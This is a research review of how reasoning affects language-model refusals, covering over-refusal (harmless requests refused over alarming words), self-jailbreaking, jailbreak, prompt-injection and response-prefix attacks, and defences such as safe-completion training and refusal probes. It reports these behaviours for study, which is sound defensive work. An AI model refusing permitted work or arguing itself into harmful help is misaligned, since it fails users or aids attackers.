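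Drafting an answer first can reveal a purpose that the request hides, and Cao and colleagues found that it worked better on disguised requests than judging the request alone. But the model that judged only the request wrote out its reasoning before deciding, so the comparison didn't test PreSafe's approach. Neither their paper nor Chen and colleagues' compares PreSafe with Answer-Then-Check, and the two papers used different models, judges and attacks.

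Less direct comparisons give mixed results. PreSafe did better on WildJailbreak than Reasoning-to-Defend, which checks safety during the reasoning. But in Zhang, Loye and colleagues' experiments, short written reasoning protected three of four models from rewritten requests better than immediate refusals did. On the fourth, Qwen3-14B, attacks succeeded 28% of the time with short reasoning and only 2% with immediate refusals. The model and the training signal may matter as much as whether the safety decision comes before or after the reasoning.

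AltTrain, the method that In and colleagues propose, falls between the two. The model restates the request in one sentence, judges in another whether it is harmful, then stops if it is and reasons normally if it isn't. They added the restatement because the model reasoned less well without it, but it might also help the model recognise a disguised harmful request while leaving it little room to argue itself into helping.

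A direct test would train the same model on the same requests to check safety either before or after drafting an answer, then measure its errors on harmful requests that look harmless and harmless requests that look harmful. It could also include a combined system that refuses obviously dangerous requests immediately and drafts answers to everything else. That system would still depend on the model refusing when it sees that its draft is harmful, and self-jailbreaking shows that a model can recognise harm and help anyway.

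## Harmless and borderline requests: Think Before Refusal and GPT-5's safe completions

Many false refusals come from a single alarming word. A model that has learned to refuse requests about killing may also refuse to explain how to kill, or stop, a Python process. Dual-use requests are harder because a full answer could help both a professional and an attacker, and a refusal helps neither.

### Writing a reflection before refusing

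In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce false refusals by training models to write a short reflection before they refuse. They fine-tuned 15 pretrained models from the Llama, Gemma and Falcon families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The training data contained 1,800 ordinary instructions with answers and 200 harmful requests with refusals. In one version of the data, the refusals had no reflection. In the other two, a reflection came before each refusal, written by the model itself in one version and by GPT-4 in the other.

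For the harmful requests, training minimises

−log P(r, y | x)

where x is the request, r the reflection and y the refusal. The ordinary examples contain no reflection, so the model still answers everyday questions directly.

The table shows averages across the 15 models. OR-Bench-Hard is a second set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and MaliciousInstruct contains plain harmful requests.

| Refusals in training | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Harmful answers, XSTest | Harmful answers, MaliciousInstruct |
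|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 26% | 49% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| Model's own reflection | 15% | 40% | 4.7% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4's reflection | 9% | 35% | 4.2% | 3.7% |

Llama 2-70B improved the most on XSTest. Its false refusals fell from 36% to 8% after training on its own reflections, and to 4% after training on GPT-4's. On average, training on the models' own reflections made harmful answers slightly more common, while training on GPT-4's had little effect. The tests included no jailbreaks, so they don't show how the training affects disguised requests.

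In Si and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 refused 12% and 14% of XSTest's harmless prompts after this training with GPT-4's reflections, compared with 8% for both 8-billion-parameter versions. These results don't support their conclusion that larger models have fewer false refusals after the training.

Think Before Refusal also varied what share of the refusals in Llama 2-7B's training data included a reflection. When none did, the model refused to answer the question about killing a Python process. When half did, it advised against killing the process and suggested restarting the computer. When all did, it identified the question as a programming task and answered it.

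These results are surprising because every reflection in the training data led to a refusal, so none found an alarming request to be harmless. Si and colleagues' explanation is that reflection makes a model rely less on alarming words.

Si and colleagues tested this by replacing words such as "kill" with neutral ones such as "love" in five prompts and measuring how much each change affected the refusal. The changes had less effect on a Llama 2-7B model trained with reflections. But this is weak evidence about false refusals, because the prompts they describe as harmless include questions about how to kill a person and how to make cocaine. A refusal of such a request should depend on the alarming word.

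### Reflection or training data?

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traces false refusals to the form of the answers used in safety training. These answers usually begin with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four pretrained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. They kept the requests the same and changed the parts of the answers or their order. The table shows averages across the four models.

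| Training answers to harmful requests | False refusals, XSTest | Harmful answers, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 58% | 1.8% |
| Stock refusal only | 54% | 0.8% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 41% | 3.0% |
| Reason only | 30% | 4.5% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 23% | 6.0% |

In the reason-only examples, the model explains why an action is dangerous or illegal without saying that it won't help. Removing the stock refusal nearly halved false refusals. Harmful answers became more common, but with GPT-5.1 rather than a Llama model as the judge, neither reason-only version gave harmful answers to more than 2% of MaliciousInstruct prompts. On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, reason-only training was about as safe as the usual format.

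The false refusal rates are higher than Si and colleagues' partly because Kim and Kim's judge counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal.

Kim and Kim also added "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts without retraining the models. The average false refusal rate on XSTest went from 58% to 57% for models trained on a refusal and a reason, from 54% to 58% for those trained on refusals alone, and from 30% to 29% for those trained on reasons alone. This generic cue to think first therefore did not narrow the gap between the models trained on reasons alone and the other two groups.

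Stock refusals seem to make models refuse harmless requests because the same opening follows every harmful request, so a model can learn to produce it whenever certain words appear. Kim and Kim found that even putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason raised the average false refusal rate from 30% to 49%. Using 15 different refusal wordings instead of one fixed style lowered the rate from 58% to 49%.

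Another experiment added stock refusals only to training answers for requests containing a particular word. When that word was "shoot", Llama 3.1-8B answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as how to shoot a photo, compared with 88% after reason-only training. When the refusals were added to requests containing other words instead, the rate was 88% to 90%. The effect was less specific for "money", where the model answered fewer harmless questions whichever word was chosen.

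Their word-attribution test is more informative than Si and colleagues' because it used harmless prompts. They removed one word at a time and measured how the model's uncertainty about its first token changed. The measure of uncertainty was entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of each possible token v. They then judged by hand which words had the most influence on Llama 3.1-8B. After training on a refusal and a reason, the most influential words were merely risky-sounding for 48 of 79 XSTest prompts and conveyed what the user wanted for only 7. After reason-only training, they conveyed what the user wanted for 78.

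Under Think Before Refusal, the model writes a reflection before it answers, and the refusals in its training data no longer begin with a stock phrase. Kim and Kim's results suggest that the second change accounts for much of the improvement. They also reduced false refusals by training on examples that give the reason first and the refusal last, which closely resemble Si and colleagues' training data. Training on the reason alone reduced false refusals further, without teaching the model to reflect and then decide.

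The reflections also contain little checking. Si and colleagues had the models copy the style of five examples that only restate an ordinary request. The sample they gave GPT-4 answers a request about killing a neighbour's dog by stating that problems with pets must be handled safely and legally, then refusing. Neither format includes a judgement of whether the request is harmful.

Some evidence does suggest that reflection itself reduces false refusals. Before training any models, Si and colleagues prompted five released chat models to explain each question step by step and then answer. False refusals on XSTest fell from 16% to 6% for Llama 2-7B and from 48% to 32% for Gemma 7B, and no model answered more than 1% of the harmful requests. Training data can't explain this difference, because the same models were tested with and without the prompt.

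This prompt explicitly asked for an explanation of the question, which may be why it worked when "Let's think step by step" didn't. Kim and Kim's models had also just learned to begin with a refusal, and the paper doesn't report how often the cue made them reason first. A direct test would be to prevent a model trained with Think Before Refusal from writing its reflection and see whether false refusals return. For now, the training data appears to account for most of the drop in false refusals in the fine-tuned models, and asking for a specific explanation can help models that already have safety training.

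### Why refusing or answering is too coarse

A model that recognises harmless requests must still decide how to handle dual-use ones. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, answered in full when the question read like a technical exercise. It refused when the user asked "how to light" the material, although the information requested was the same.

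Suppose 100 people send the same technical question and one of them intends harm. The model can't tell from the text which person that is. Refusing would fail the other 99, but a full answer would give the attacker what they need. The model can instead give a less detailed, general explanation, which may help many of the 99 while adding little to what the attacker can do.

A draft-and-check system that can only return or refuse a draft has the same limitation. One dangerous detail can block an otherwise useful answer, and if the check misses that detail, the user gets the whole draft.

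### Safe-completion training

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI developed safe-completion training to give models more options, and used it for GPT-5. The aim is to make the answer as helpful as possible within the safety policy. The method builds on deliberative alignment, but in the fine-tuning examples the model chooses between three kinds of reply:

- a direct answer to a harmless request
- general guidance without operational details, if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't forbid it
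- a refusal with a short reason and, where possible, a safe alternative

OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on illegal activity from whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For instance, a model may now give a broad overview of common car theft methods, but not actionable instructions. If a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

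Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A serious violation has s = 0, while a minor one falls somewhere in between. Helpfulness includes doing what the user asked, but a model can also earn it by explaining a refusal well or offering a useful alternative. The table applies the formula to a dual-use question with invented scores.

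| Reply | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical answer | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Answer with some borderline details | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because the reward is the product of h and s, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation. If the reward were their average, the full technical answer would get 0.50, nearly as much as the flat refusal's 0.55.

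Under the formula, a minor violation can still score higher than a flat refusal, as the table shows. This may help explain why safe-completion training slightly increased the number of unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, though the team thinks the additional failures were probably less severe.

### Results by type of intent

In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, but those models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

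The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, judged whether each reply was safe, and rated the safe replies from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. The table shows the effect of replacing refusal training with safe-completion training.

| Intent | Safety, controlled comparison | Helpfulness, controlled comparison | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 |
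|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

The controlled result for dual-use prompts is the best evidence for the method, because safety and helpfulness both improved when only the safety training changed. The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is less impressive because of how helpfulness is scored. A flat refusal scores 1, a reply with safety education scores 2 and one with a useful alternative can score 3, so teaching a model to refuse more constructively raises its score almost automatically.

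The unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison on these prompts, safety was about the same and helpfulness rose by roughly half a point.

Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automated ratings. Three to five people compared the replies to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of replies safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's reply 30%. They rated 90% of GPT-5's replies safe and 85% of o3's.

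These tests did not include attackers who adapt to the model's replies. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the risk that someone who can't get a full answer may still be able to get a model to move from general guidance to specifics.

### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI has kept the approach in its newer models. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader shift from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Answer-Then-Check's supportive replies to self-harm requests are a narrower example of this shift.

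The main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the "safe completion rate". It measures only whether the model's replies and actions stay within the safety policy, so even a flat refusal can pass. OpenAI called a similar measure "not_unsafe" for GPT-5.6. In a separate comparison that also covered helpfulness, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful on legitimate ones, with fewer needless refusals and judgmental caveats.

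Astra can also refuse more dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. Two people can therefore ask the same question and get different answers, which partly addresses the problem that text alone doesn't reveal intent. But this depends on OpenAI flagging the right users, and a mistaken flag could make the model less useful to someone with a legitimate purpose.

Outright refusals are still important for the most dangerous requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks asking for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

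This behaviour can change between versions of a model. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests on one biological misuse test when OpenAI's separate biological classifiers were off. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused these requests from the start.

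### Harm spread over several answers

Safe-completion training scores one prompt and one final reply at a time, but several replies can each be harmless and still provide something dangerous together. Checking each reply more carefully doesn't help if the harm exists only in the combination.

A self-check can use earlier messages in the same conversation if they are still in the model's context. OpenAI tests this with conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent. It also tests a safeguard that combines safety signals from separate conversations.

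This limit matters more for partial answers than for flat refusals, because a user can combine general guidance with other answers. Detecting harm from the combination requires information about those other answers, which a check may not have if the user got them through another account or from another company's model.

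## Does thinking change the decision to refuse?

A safety check in a model's reasoning can help only if the reasoning affects what the model does next. In June 2026, Ri and colleagues at Princeton University tested this on four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They found that whether a model would refuse was largely determined before or soon after it began to reason.

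The main tests used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, and 2,885 harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals. The team chose hard test sets because the stronger models already refused nearly all the harmful requests in several common test sets. Four guard models classified each final answer as a refusal or not.

### Predicting refusal from the first token

As a language model processes a token, it computes an internal state, a long list of numbers it uses to choose the next token. Ri and colleagues recorded this state at the first token of the reasoning. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers, to predict whether the model would end up refusing.

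Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random prompt the model later refused as more likely to be refused than a random prompt the model answered. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.95 on prompts they hadn't seen in training. When they had to predict either a refusal or an answer, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and answers weighted equally. A classifier that saw only the first token's text did little better than guessing, so the information was in the model's internal state rather than the opening word.

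Probes placed at 20 points along the prompt predicted poorly until the last few points, where they improved sharply. The model therefore seems to form something like a decision as it finishes reading the request.

A second measure compared the internal states behind refusals with those behind answers at each point t in the reasoning:

J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / tr Σ(t)

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average states for refused and answered prompts, and tr Σ measures the variation within the two groups. A large J means the groups are easy to tell apart. J started high, fell during the reasoning and rose again at the end. Five more models, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, showed the same pattern. The dip doesn't necessarily mean the models became undecided, because the state in the middle of a sentence also has to carry information about the words to come.

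Some of the probe's success may come from recognising types of prompt. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench, 43% of those from FalseReject and 3% of those from CoCoNot. A probe that recognised only which of these three sets a prompt came from would score about 0.67, well below the measured scores, so this can't explain all of the probe's success.

An accurate prediction also doesn't make the reasoning redundant. A teacher may be able to predict which pupils will solve a problem, but the pupils still have to work it out. Ri and colleagues cite similar findings from other reasoning tasks, where probes can often predict the final answer from a model's early states on easy questions but do much worse on hard ones.

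### Cutting the reasoning short

The next experiment tested how soon the outcome becomes fixed. For each prompt, Ri and colleagues generated eight chains of thought and cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut they generated eight final answers. If a share q of those answers were refusals, the disagreement among them is

V = 4q(1 − q)

V is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If each answer were decided by a coin toss, V would average 0.875. The measured average was below 0.2 after only 20% of the reasoning, and it fell further at later cuts. Since one dissenting answer in eight gives a V of 0.44, more than half of the cuts at 20% must have produced eight answers of the same kind.

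Ri and colleagues conclude that a model mostly follows the direction set by its early reasoning and rarely revises it. Low disagreement among the answers is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because reliable reasoning would produce it too. For example, eight attempts at an easy sum all give the same total, even though each attempt has to work it out. V would also be zero at both cuts if the model reversed its decision, with all eight answers complying after 20% of the reasoning and all eight refusing after 100%.

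Average error rates with the reasoning cut off at different points show that most of the models complied more with both harmful and harmless prompts as they reasoned longer. GPT-OSS-20B instead refused more of both. Forcing the models to reason past their normal stopping point made little further difference.

The first 20% may also contain the reasoning that matters. In a 1,000-token chain of thought, that is 200 tokens, more than enough to restate a request and judge it. AltTrain does both in two sentences. Comparing the eight chains of thought for the same prompt would show how much the early reasoning affects the decision. If some led to refusals and others to compliance, the difference would have come from what the model wrote in the first 20%, or from the chance events that shaped it.

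### Changes of stance

Models often appear to switch between refusing and complying as they reason, for instance by raising a safety concern and then concluding that the request is acceptable. Ri and colleagues tested whether these switches affect the answer. They generated four chains of thought for each of 500 prompts and had three language models from different companies label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral.

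Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought contained at least one change of stance. For each change, the team generated 100 final answers from the text just before it and 100 from the text just after it. The effect was

Δ = s(q_after − q_before)

where q is the share of refusals and s is +1 for a turn towards refusal and −1 for a turn towards compliance. A positive Δ means that the answers moved the way the text did.

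Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers generated from the earlier text were already of one kind. A model could therefore write several sentences of apparent doubt while its answer stayed almost certain.

Labelling errors could inflate the share of stance changes that appear to have no effect. All three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences, and a stance change recorded by mistake wouldn't be expected to alter the answer. The test would also usually miss a modest effect, such as a rise in refusals from 50% to 60%, but that matters less here because so many outcomes were locked.

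When a change of stance in the chain of thought significantly affected the answers, it moved them in the expected direction 87% to 98% of the time. Written deliberation can therefore affect the decision, but it rarely did in these models. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.2 changes of stance per chain of thought, of which only 0.1 had a measurable effect. GPT-OSS-20B averaged only 0.32 changes, but over a quarter of them had a measurable effect.

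### Thinking on and off

Switching the reasoning off tests its overall effect more directly. Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and recorded whether the model refused in more than half of each set. Across the models and the two kinds of prompt, 70% to 97% of prompts got the same result with and without reasoning.

Reasoning changed the usual outcome for up to 30% of prompts, a substantial effect, but no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi refused fewer harmless prompts but complied with more harmful ones, while GPT-OSS-20B did the reverse. Counting smaller shifts that left the usual outcome unchanged gave similar results, with Phi as a mild exception.

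GPT-OSS-20B may differ because of its training. OpenAI trained its o-series models to consult a safety policy while they reason, and similar training would make GPT-OSS more likely to use its chain of thought to find grounds for refusal. Models trained to reason mainly on mathematics and code have had less training in applying that reasoning to safety.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, January 2026), a larger study from Huawei, also found that the effect depends on the model. It tested ten open models that can answer with or without reasoning. On harmful requests with no attack, reasoning tended to make them less safe. The table gives detailed results for four models on SORRY-Bench when nobody tampers with the model's reasoning or reply.

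| Model | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Unsafe reasoning or answer, thinking on | Unsafe answers, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.5% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.3% | 21.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.3% | 15.4% | 6.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 9.1% | 12.3% | 14.9% |
| Average | 10.8% | 16.3% | 9.3% |

Li and colleagues compare the second column with the third, where reasoning looks much worse, with 16.3% of replies unsafe against 9.3% without it. But this comparison counts a reply as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer is harmful, and when a model doesn't reason, only its answer can be harmful. For answers alone, the average gap shrinks to 1.5 points. The three Qwen models still gave more harmful answers when they reasoned, while GLM-4.5-Air gave fewer.

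When the prompts included jailbreaks, reasoning helped GLM-4.5-Air, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B and both sizes of GPT-OSS, but it made the Qwen3 models and Huawei's own openPangu more vulnerable.

Reasoning helped most consistently against response prefix attacks, in which the attacker supplies the opening of the model's reply. The stronger version of this attack drew unsafe replies to AdvBench's requests from GPT-OSS-120B 35.2% of the time with reasoning off and never with reasoning on. Across all 32 models in the study, reasoning lowered the stronger attack's success rate by 5.8 percentage points.

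When a model reasons, these attacks also put the attacker's text in its reasoning instead of its answer, so the model can still reject the text before answering. Part of the benefit may therefore come simply from having a separate answer left to write.

In February 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues at Peking University reported larger losses in safety from reasoning in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. They compared two models with reasoning on and off. The table shows the share of safe replies to AdvBench's harmful requests, both as written and in six kinds of jailbreak.

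| Model | No attack, thinking off → on | Jailbreaks, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.0% → 97.3% | 75.6% → 52.0% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 99.8% → 75.0% | 84.3% → 42.1% |

A single instruction describing the model as a safe assistant closed much of the gap for Qwen3-8B under jailbreaks, raising the safe rate to 98.8% with reasoning off and 90.8% with it on. Wang and colleagues suggest that each reasoning step gives a jailbreak another chance to influence the model, which fits the self-jailbreaking seen in other studies.

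The Pangu table may understate how safe the model's final answers were. With reasoning on and no attack, the model refused 86.2% of requests, but the judge rated only 75.0% of its replies safe, so the judge must have marked at least 11% of the replies as both refusals and unsafe. This could happen if the judge also read harmful text in the reasoning.

Commercial developers have also published a little evidence. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reports results separately for standard and extended thinking, and both show slight safety gains over Opus 4. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests, reports that extended thinking increased false refusals in Claude Opus 4.5. The overall rate was only 0.23%, about one harmless request in 430, so any increase affected few users. The comparison is harder to repeat on newer models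 because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* lists a single thinking mode for both.

### Longer reasoning

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found early evidence that reasoning could protect models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, they attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much computation the models spent on reasoning. The models had no special training against these attacks.

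Most of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In one, the model had to solve a sum and ignore a marked block of text where the attacker tried to make it give a different number. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. As the models reasoned for longer, the attacker's chance of success often fell towards zero. In some cases it rose at first, since a model may need some reasoning before it can follow the attacker's instructions at all.

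Longer reasoning was less reliable against misuse prompts, which ask for harmful help. A second language model that kept rewriting these prompts often found a version that did not clearly break the safety policy. Human reviewers also struggled to agree on such cases. Zaremba and colleagues compare the policy to a law and the model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law but doesn't make a vague law clearer.

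They list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack: it must separate instructions from other text, a policy must exist, the model must know the policy, and it must apply the policy to unfamiliar cases. Their results concern only the last condition. They also found that attackers can target the reasoning itself, for example by getting a model to think less.

In July 2025, Wu, Xiang and colleagues from Princeton, Nvidia and other institutions repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They set the length of the reasoning directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by cutting the model off at the limit and prompting it to continue if it stopped early.

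Longer reasoning again helped with clear rules. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. It also kept a secret key from users more often, with its success rate rising from about 60% to 80%. But on SORRY-Bench's harmful requests, Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every length, and the other models changed little. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to settle. In the other two tests, the prompt specified what to protect or ignore, so longer reasoning gave the model more chance to notice and apply that instruction.

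The benefit also depended on hiding the reasoning from the attacker. When Wu and colleagues looked for harmful text in the chain of thought instead of the answer, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. In the test with planted instructions, the share of safe results for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from about 90% to below 20%. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20% to 40%.

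Part of the reason is that a longer text has more places in which to reveal something harmful, just as repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of revealing something harmful, 100 tokens would do so about 1% of the time and 16,000 tokens about 80% of the time. Real risks are neither equal nor independent from token to token, so these figures only illustrate the effect. How much this matters depends on the attack. A harmful recipe in visible reasoning is useful to an attacker, while a mention of a planted instruction may do no damage. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove every risk, because some models can use tools while they reason and might take a harmful action before answering.

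*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (October 2025) offers one explanation for why reasoning helps some models more than others. It found that extra computation adds more protection to models that already resist an attack fairly well, and proposes that this works best when the attack resembles the training data. On this view, developers should train a model on attacks before letting it reason for longer. The Princeton results partly fit this explanation. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest attack success rate of the four models and was the only one to resist more of the harmful prompts with reasoning on than off. But it also refused more harmless prompts, so part of its gain may just be greater caution.

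### Nine defences tested again

If reasoning rarely changes the decision whether to refuse, defences that rely on reasoning should have trouble blocking attacks without causing false refusals. Ri and colleagues tested nine such defences on their four models.

Three of the defences intervene while the model is reasoning. SafePath starts the reasoning with a short safety reminder. SafeRemind inserts a reminder when the model's next-word prediction suddenly becomes more certain. Progressive Self-Reflection makes the model pause at intervals to check whether its text so far is harmful.

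The other six retrain the model. STAR-1 and SafeKey use reasoning written by other models, and R1-ACT teaches a model to assess early on whether a request is harmful. ThinkSafe trains a model on its own safe reasoning, and STAIR uses preferences between reasoned answers. RAPO trains a model to match the depth of its safety reasoning to the risk. The table lists attack success and then false refusals for three of the models.

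| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| Progressive Self-Reflection | 86.9% / 6.1% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 29.8% / 42.7% |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% / 11.0% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 21.3% / 49.2% |
| SafePath | 68.2% / 13.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% / 28.0% | 52.7% / 33.5% | 71.0% / 19.4% |
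| R1-ACT | 57.0% / 37.8% | 53.5% / 39.2% | 54.6% / 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% | 40.8% / 40.8% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% / 35.0% | 55.4% / 53.4% | 44.0% / 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% / 45.3% | 47.5% / 38.8% | 26.4% / 68.6% |

None of the 36 combinations of model and defence lowered both the attack success rate and the false refusal rate. ThinkSafe, for example, cut attack success on Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised false refusals from 6.0% to 44.6%. False refusal rates would be much lower in everyday use, because the harmless prompts came from sets designed to provoke refusals. Without a defence, GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but only 8% of XSTest's.

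Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mainly redistribute refusals and don't make models better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is too pessimistic for some combinations of model and defence. With ThinkSafe, Qwen3-8B refused 69% of harmful prompts and 44.6% of harmless ones. If training had only made it more likely to refuse, and no better at telling them apart, it would have refused about 62% of harmful prompts at the same rate of harmless refusals, under a standard statistical model of such decisions.

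The difference is larger for RAPO on Olmo, where attack success fell from 70.6% to 17.7% and false refusals rose from 21.2% to 49.9%. If training had only made the model more likely to refuse any prompt, it would have refused about 60% of harmful prompts, but it refused 82%. These estimates are rough because they assume that a model's internal ratings of how harmful prompts are follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless ones. They suggest that some of the training did improve the models' ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it also raised false refusals to a level few services would accept.

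Other combinations clearly made judgement worse. With Progressive Self-Reflection, Phi refused 70.6% of harmless prompts and only 67.3% of harmful ones. STAR-1 and SafeKey nearly tripled attack success on GPT-OSS-20B, perhaps because training on another model's reasoning disrupted GPT-OSS's existing safety behaviour. Each method kept its original data and settings on every model, so some might do better after tuning.

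In Ri and colleagues' tests, Progressive Self-Reflection had no effect on attacks against Qwen3-8B. On Olmo, it lowered attack success from 70.6% to 38.0% but raised false refusals from 21.2% to 43.5%. Phan and colleagues had tested the program by checking the answer as the model wrote it. Ri and colleagues ran the checks only within the reasoning, at most four times per prompt, so a harmful answer that followed harmless-looking reasoning would never be checked. Their result is good evidence that a few early checks on the reasoning can fail, but weak evidence about checks on the answer.

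The defences that intervene during reasoning also made changes of stance rarer. On Olmo, all three cut both the total number of changes and the number that affected the answer by more than 60%. Ri and colleagues see this as a loss of deliberation. A drop isn't necessarily bad, since a model that judges a request correctly at the start doesn't need to change its stance. But on Olmo and Phi, false refusals rose so much that the drop probably just reflects a stronger tendency to refuse.

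The effect of training depended on who wrote the reasoning. After ThinkSafe or STAIR, which use the model's own reasoning, the first-token probe still predicted refusals well, but changes of stance that mattered became rarer. STAR-1 and SafeKey lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.11 but left the number of such changes about the same. Later reasoning may therefore have played a larger part in those models' decisions, or the decisions may just have become less consistent.

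### Does the written reasoning cause the decision?

Li and colleagues' figures show that a model's reasoning and its answer often differ in whether they are harmful. Under the stronger response prefix attack, nine models wrote harmful reasoning for an average of 26.0% of SORRY-Bench's requests and harmful answers for 16.6%. At least one was harmful for 32.5%, so both were harmful for about 10.1%. Roughly six in ten cases of harmful reasoning therefore still ended in a safe answer. Another 6.5% of requests got a harmful answer after reasoning that the judge considered safe.

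The safe answers show that harmful reasoning doesn't commit a model to helping. The model may have recovered because of a later sentence in its reasoning, or because it tended to refuse from the start. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the text while keeping everything else the same. Yong and Bach came close to this when they rewrote models' excuses for helping. Their results suggest that what a model writes can influence its decision, even if most of what Ri and colleagues' models wrote did not.

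Ri and colleagues also tested four fairly small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and used single prompts rather than conversations. They acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently, but see no reason to assume that size alone would solve the problem.

The nine defences did not include Answer-Then-Check or SInternal. Omitting Answer-Then-Check matters more, because at the first token of its reasoning a model has only the request to judge, and a draft answer would later give it something new to judge.

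With SInternal, the first-token probe could show whether the model has already settled on refusing before it mentions any risk.

A direct test of Answer-Then-Check would keep the request the same and swap the draft. If the model bases its decision on the draft, replacing a harmful draft with a harmless one should often turn a refusal into an answer, and the reverse swap should turn an answer into a refusal. If the decision stays the same whichever draft the model reads, the check is only an explanation of a decision the model made when it read the request.
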